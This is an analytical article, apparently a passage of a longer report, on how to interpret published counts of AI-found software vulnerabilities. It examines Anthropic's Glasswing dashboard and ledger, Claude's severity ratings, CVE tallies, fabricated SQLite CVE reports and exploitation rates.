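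Stenberg considers AI code analysers significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier kind of analyser. They can detect code that contradicts the comment beside it, check configurations for which the project can't run its other tools, and use knowledge of the protocols that curl implements. AISLE's engineers have found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year using their company's AI tools. Invented reports, once a serious problem at curl, have practically disappeared since spring 2026.

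He still thinks AI systems are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and adds that human reporters are too. Users had never run into most of the problems in the November batch, and the maintainers had to read a long report about each. He writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

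## Reading a published count of AI-found vulnerabilities

curl's maintainers explain their verdicts one by one, but most readers see only a total that covers hundreds of projects. Anthropic publishes one of the more detailed ones. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so they can find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard.

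Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Readers can't check this count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products.

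### Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026

Anthropic gives these totals for its open-source scanning:

| Stage | Findings | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude produced a distinct crash or a hypothesis about a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms examined the finding |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | The firm decided that the bug was real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Anthropic or a firm sent the finding to the maintainer |
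| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix after getting the report |

The reported findings aren't a subset of the confirmed ones, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings (63%) to maintainers without a firm's review. It warns that these may include false positives. Only the other 1,862 had passed review, which leaves over 4,000 confirmed findings that maintainers hadn't received. Some of those duplicate known bugs, and others are waiting until somebody has time to report them.

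Outside firms had not examined 83% of the candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Its OSS-Scanner service avoids this bottleneck by sending unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. As more projects join, the reported total will depend less on how many findings people have checked first.

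The totals can also fall. Anthropic's ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report had 7,349 entries on 2 November. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 1,654 of them were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the ledger. Anthropic says three of its November totals were lower than in October because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The 37,966 candidates may well include many more duplicates that nobody has noticed.

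### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic advertises a true positive rate of 94.2%, which is 6,009 confirmed findings out of 6,376 reviewed. A finding counts if the firm confirmed that the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it. It still counts if the maintainer probably won't fix the bug, for instance because the project's threat model excludes it or attackers can't usually reach the faulty code. The freezing bug on the tennis club's settings page would therefore count as a true positive.

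Anthropic's reason is that the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers see the reports, so nobody yet knows which bugs the maintainers will consider out of scope. The rate is good evidence that Claude rarely invents bugs, at least among the findings the firms reviewed, but it doesn't measure how many of the real bugs help an attacker.

Curl's verdicts on OSS-Scanner's findings fit the 94.2% figure quite well, although VulnCheck thinks they cast doubt on it. About 91% of curl's November batch were real problems, though only 11% were vulnerabilities.

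Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. A patch shows that somebody who knows the software agreed the code was wrong. But maintainers also patch ordinary bugs, so the 629 patches aren't a count of boundary crossings either. An unpatched flaw may still be serious, because the maintainer may not have got to it yet.

Cornelißen also recommends judging a scanner by the share of its findings that maintainers fix. His own small AI-assisted programme has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and 80% now have fixes, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. He credits his programme's checks before reporting. That may be right, but more than half of Anthropic's reports were less than two months old on 2 November, so the percentages can't be fairly compared yet.

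### How many severity ratings survived review

As of Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked the model's severity ratings for 1,752 of those.

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
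| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

So 658 of the 1,752, more than a third, lost the label. Three-quarters of those were real bugs that the model had overrated.

Reviewers assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings and rated 62.4% of those high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and projected that nearly 3,900 would turn out to be high or critical. This assumes the 4,450 unassessed findings were like the assessed ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the rest will be high or critical.

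The November dashboard seems to show a large improvement over May. It compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms agreed on 1,373 of those, or 96%. The equivalent figure in May, leaving out invalid findings, was 69%.

Claude's ratings may have improved, but the two groups of findings aren't comparable. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high-severity flaws. A finding that a firm downgraded to low is therefore less likely to reach the ledger and be counted as a disagreement.

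Even in November, the firms kept Claude's critical rating for only 170 of 302 findings (56%), though they agreed with its ratings on 88% of findings overall. A published count of critical vulnerabilities based on Claude's ratings would fall by almost half after review.

### Claude's ratings and the maintainers'

The gap is much wider when maintainers do the rating. In September 2026 Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, looked at the findings on the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

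Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Garrity suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement because no severity expert wrote it a careful prompt. Claude might also make the errors that Feng and colleagues found in other models, such as rating a possible impact as if the attacker had achieved it.

It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the ledger gives severity levels without the individual CVSS ratings. Garrity (2026) had already complained about this in June in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. The complaint was fair, because without those ratings a reader can't see where Claude and a maintainer disagree.

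Part of the gap may come from how Anthropic chose which findings to report. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flaws deserve a high rating. A model underrates 20 of those and wrongly rates 20 others high, so its total of 100 high-severity flaws is still correct. If reviewers check only the flaws that the model rated high, they will downgrade 20 and never see the 20 that it underrated. The model will look biased toward high ratings, even though its errors cancel out.

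A similar effect appears in the November data. The firms lowered 57 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, but they also raised 38 that it had rated medium or low, so their total of 1,411 high or critical findings was close to Claude's 1,430. The effect would have to be extreme to explain the whole 40-point gap with maintainers, so Claude probably does overrate flaws by maintainers' standards.

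### Why the totals for fixes differ

Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard and ledger gave different numbers of fixed flaws. The difference had grown by November.

| Anthropic's total | Early September | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched, on the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |
| Fixed, on the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |

VulnCheck's November headline figures come from the ledger, which shows only 15 new fixes in two months. The dashboard shows about 14 times as many.

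The dashboard counts every reported finding for which a maintainer has since released a fix. Anthropic reveals a finding's details in the ledger only when the *disclosure window* closes, usually about 45 days after a patch, so that people have time to install the fix before attackers can read about the flaw. An entry probably isn't marked as fixed until then, which would make the 217 the part of the 629 that Anthropic has revealed.

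The delay can't be the whole explanation, though. At least 421 flaws had patches by early September, and the 45 days had passed for those by late October. The ledger should have listed roughly 421 fixes by 2 November, about twice as many as it did. Anthropic allows exceptions to its schedule and updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may account for the rest of the gap. VulnCheck is right that the records don't reconcile, but it shouldn't treat the smaller number as the number of fixes.

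Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, and as withdrawn when somebody else already knew about the bug. VulnCheck also misread the duplicates, arguing that they had multiplied because other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. This does sometimes happen, and Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those 18 reports made no difference to harm, but finding the flaws still took the same skill.

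Press coverage can add further errors. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, although most of the reported ones had not gone through the firms' review. He also says that 4,866 is almost 13% of those 5,276, but it is 92% of them and 13% of the 37,966 candidates.

Anthropic hadn't replied to Poireault when he published. In its dashboard notes, Anthropic defines duplicates and says what the true positive rate includes, which answers some of VulnCheck's objections, but it doesn't address the missing CVSS ratings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen, who checked its figures, runs a programme that does similar work to Anthropic's.

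In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to take its data on trust. The ledger is much larger now, but most entries are still little more than digital fingerprints, so outsiders can't grade the findings yet.

### Counting CVEs instead

Critics often count CVEs because the records are public, but the total depends heavily on which credits are counted. In April 2026, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic. Of those, 40 credited the company's researchers, and only one mentioned Glasswing.

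By 9 November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck treats the small share as evidence that Glasswing hasn't met the expectations set at its launch. But the count omits flaws that maintainers fixed without requesting a CVE, and flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own products and didn't credit to Anthropic. It can also include the same flaw twice, since at least four findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE identifiers each.

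Industry-wide counts have grown much faster. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, but that more people looking for bugs may explain some too. The CVE team for Linux, one of the 21, also cleared a backlog of 432 that month. The count excludes low- and medium-severity flaws, but it doesn't separate flaws that give a stranger control from those an attacker can use only with an administrator's login.

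### Findings that clearly cross a boundary

Some of the bugs that AI systems find are harmful. Anthropic's dashboard includes flaws whose titles alone describe a boundary crossing, though other titles don't make clear whether the flaw crosses one.

| Flaw | Attacker's starting position | Gain | Rating shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26980 in Ghost, a publishing platform | No account | Reading anything in the database | Critical |
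| CVE-2026-29198 in Rocket.Chat, a chat service | No login | Administrator rights | Critical |
| CVE-2026-43074 in the Linux kernel | An ordinary user | Higher rights on the machine | High |
| CVE-2026-5199 in Temporal, which runs automated tasks | Access to one customer area (*namespace*) | Changing or deleting tasks in another | Low |
| CVE-2026-44421 in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program | Not in the title | Not in the title | Critical |

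The last two rows show why a count of critical flaws is a poor substitute for a count of crossings. The Temporal flaw breaks the separation between two users' work, yet it has the lowest rating. The FreeRDP flaw may well be as serious as its rating indicates, but its title describes only a memory error.

The best evidence comes from the projects that had to fix the flaws. The FreeBSD operating system project (2026) credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" with finding CVE-2026-4747. An attacker who has at most an ordinary account and can send data to an affected file server can run code in its kernel, which gives them control of the machine.

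FreeBSD's advisory is inconsistent about whether the attacker needs to log in. One paragraph states that they don't, and the next refers to an "authenticated user". The developer's note on the fix, markj's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), says "unauthenticated". The flaw crosses a trust boundary either way, but its severity score may differ. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4747* lists it at 8.8, the score the CVSS 3.1 formula gives if the attacker needs an ordinary account. If no account is needed, the formula gives 9.8.

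Also, the kernel is vulnerable only if the server has loaded a particular security module. An evaluator who counts flaws in the default configuration would have to check whether FreeBSD loads that module by default.

Anthropic's example from wolfSSL, an encryption library, involves a different kind of gain, the ability to impersonate someone the victim's software is supposed to recognise. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates, which would let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) credits Carlini and rates the flaw 9.3, or critical. It lists the privileges required as low rather than none, which is odd, since a stranger running a fake website wouldn't need an account.

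The public description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), is much milder than Anthropic's. It mentions "reduced security" of certificate checks and limits the flaw to copies of wolfSSL with certain other signature types enabled. Anthropic says billions of devices use wolfSSL, but that isn't the number at risk. As with any library, the evaluator needs a named application and its settings to grade the flaw.

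Mozilla's results are the strongest evidence that such findings aren't isolated. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes the Firefox team as saying it had worked "around the clock" since February to find and fix flaws with AI models.

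Mozilla is a Glasswing partner, so it isn't a neutral judge of Anthropic's models. Still, its developers know the browser and would have little reason to spend months fixing flaws they considered unimportant. Browsers routinely open pages from untrusted sites, so the attacker's assumed starting position is usually realistic. The total of 271 doesn't show how many flaws would let a web page take control of the computer and how many would leave the attacker inside the browser's sandbox.

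Garrity also describes a flaw in ActiveMQ, Apache's messaging software, that attackers have since exploited. Naveen Sunkavally found it with Claude's help and called the work "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". He added that Claude often finds interesting things that he wouldn't bother to report. Someone has therefore already selected published successes like this one, and a raw scan of the same code would look less impressive.

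### The invented SQLite vulnerabilities

A count can also include flaws that don't exist. The 54 invented CVEs that JFrog exposed in July 2026 were mostly reports about SQLite, a widely used database library. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how JFrog tested six of them, which had published severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8. JFrog's researchers compared each claim with SQLite's source code, then ran the supplied demonstration on a clean copy of the program, and nothing crashed.

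The reports gave detailed but incorrect information. Two reports named functions that weren't in the version they claimed to describe. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. A fourth credited a new release with fixing the flaw, although the developers hadn't changed the relevant file.

Those errors take minutes to find, but nobody looked for them before publication. The reports came through a public form run by MITRE, which operates the CVE Program. Hipp (2026), a SQLite developer, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the SQLite developers. Red Hat scored one of the fakes at 10, then lowered it the next day to 7.6, which is still a high score.

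According to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), MITRE appeared to reject the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. JFrog had judged one of the 55 reports to describe a real bug, so MITRE may have rejected a genuine finding along with the fakes. Anyone counting AI-written CVEs should record the date and check later for rejected entries. Checking the project's own security page for the flaw also helps, since none of the six appeared there.

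### Exploitation rates

Another way to judge AI-found flaws is to count how many attackers exploit. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists totaling 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The overall rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.4%, so he concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others. VulnCheck's November update put the rate for Anthropic's CVEs lower, at two in 442, or 0.45%.

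Exploitation is good evidence that a flaw crosses a trust boundary, because attackers rarely bother with flaws that gain them nothing. One of the two is the Ghost flaw that lets a stranger read the database, which VulnCheck saw attackers try to exploit on its decoy machines.

A low exploitation rate is much weaker evidence that flaws are harmless, because attacks take time to appear. For flaws first exploited in early 2026, the median delay after publication was 80 days. Many AI-found flaws were newer than that when Garrity counted them. He warns that, because of this delay, figures for recent flaws will probably rise.

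The two rates in his comparison also measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of flaws in a fixed group that attackers have exploited. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly recorded as exploited in six months, some of them published years earlier, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. It would be fairer to compare AI-found flaws with other flaws published in the same month and follow both for a year.

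The counts of exploited flaws are also small, which makes the rates uncertain. With 14 exploited out of 1,061, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. With two out of 442, it could be roughly 0.05% to 1.6%. These ranges overlap, so the Anthropic figure doesn't show that the flaws it covers are safer than average.

A more basic problem, which also affects CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, is that fixing a dangerous flaw before attackers learn of it lowers the exploitation rate. A programme that worked perfectly would have a rate of zero, and so would one that found only harmless bugs. EPSS estimates the chance of an attack within 30 days. Shodan lists its forecast for FreeBSD's CVE-2026-4747 as 0.2%, although the flaw can give an attacker control of a server.

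### Questions to ask about any count

Four questions usually show how much a published count can support.

1. Who confirmed the findings, and did they run the software?
2. Which threat model did they use?
3. What access did the attacker start with?
4. What did the attacker gain?

The answers vary widely among the counts and flaws above.

| Claim | Who confirmed it | Threat model | Starting position | Gain |
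|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 37,966 candidates | Mostly nobody | None required | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's 6,009 valid findings | Outside firms | Includes bugs outside the project's own | Not given for the total | Not given for the total |
| Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes | Firefox's developers | Presumably Mozilla's | Not given for the total | Not given for the total |
| FreeBSD's CVE-2026-4747 | FreeBSD's developers | FreeBSD's | Network access, perhaps with an account | Control of the kernel |
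| The invented SQLite flaws | Nobody | None | Irrelevant | None |

If a publisher doesn't answer the last two questions, a reader can grade a random sample of the published findings. If 10 out of 50 cross a boundary, the share among all the published findings is probably between about 10% and 35%. That estimate is imprecise but far more informative than an ungraded total. It doesn't apply to findings that are still secret, because the publisher chose which ones to report first.
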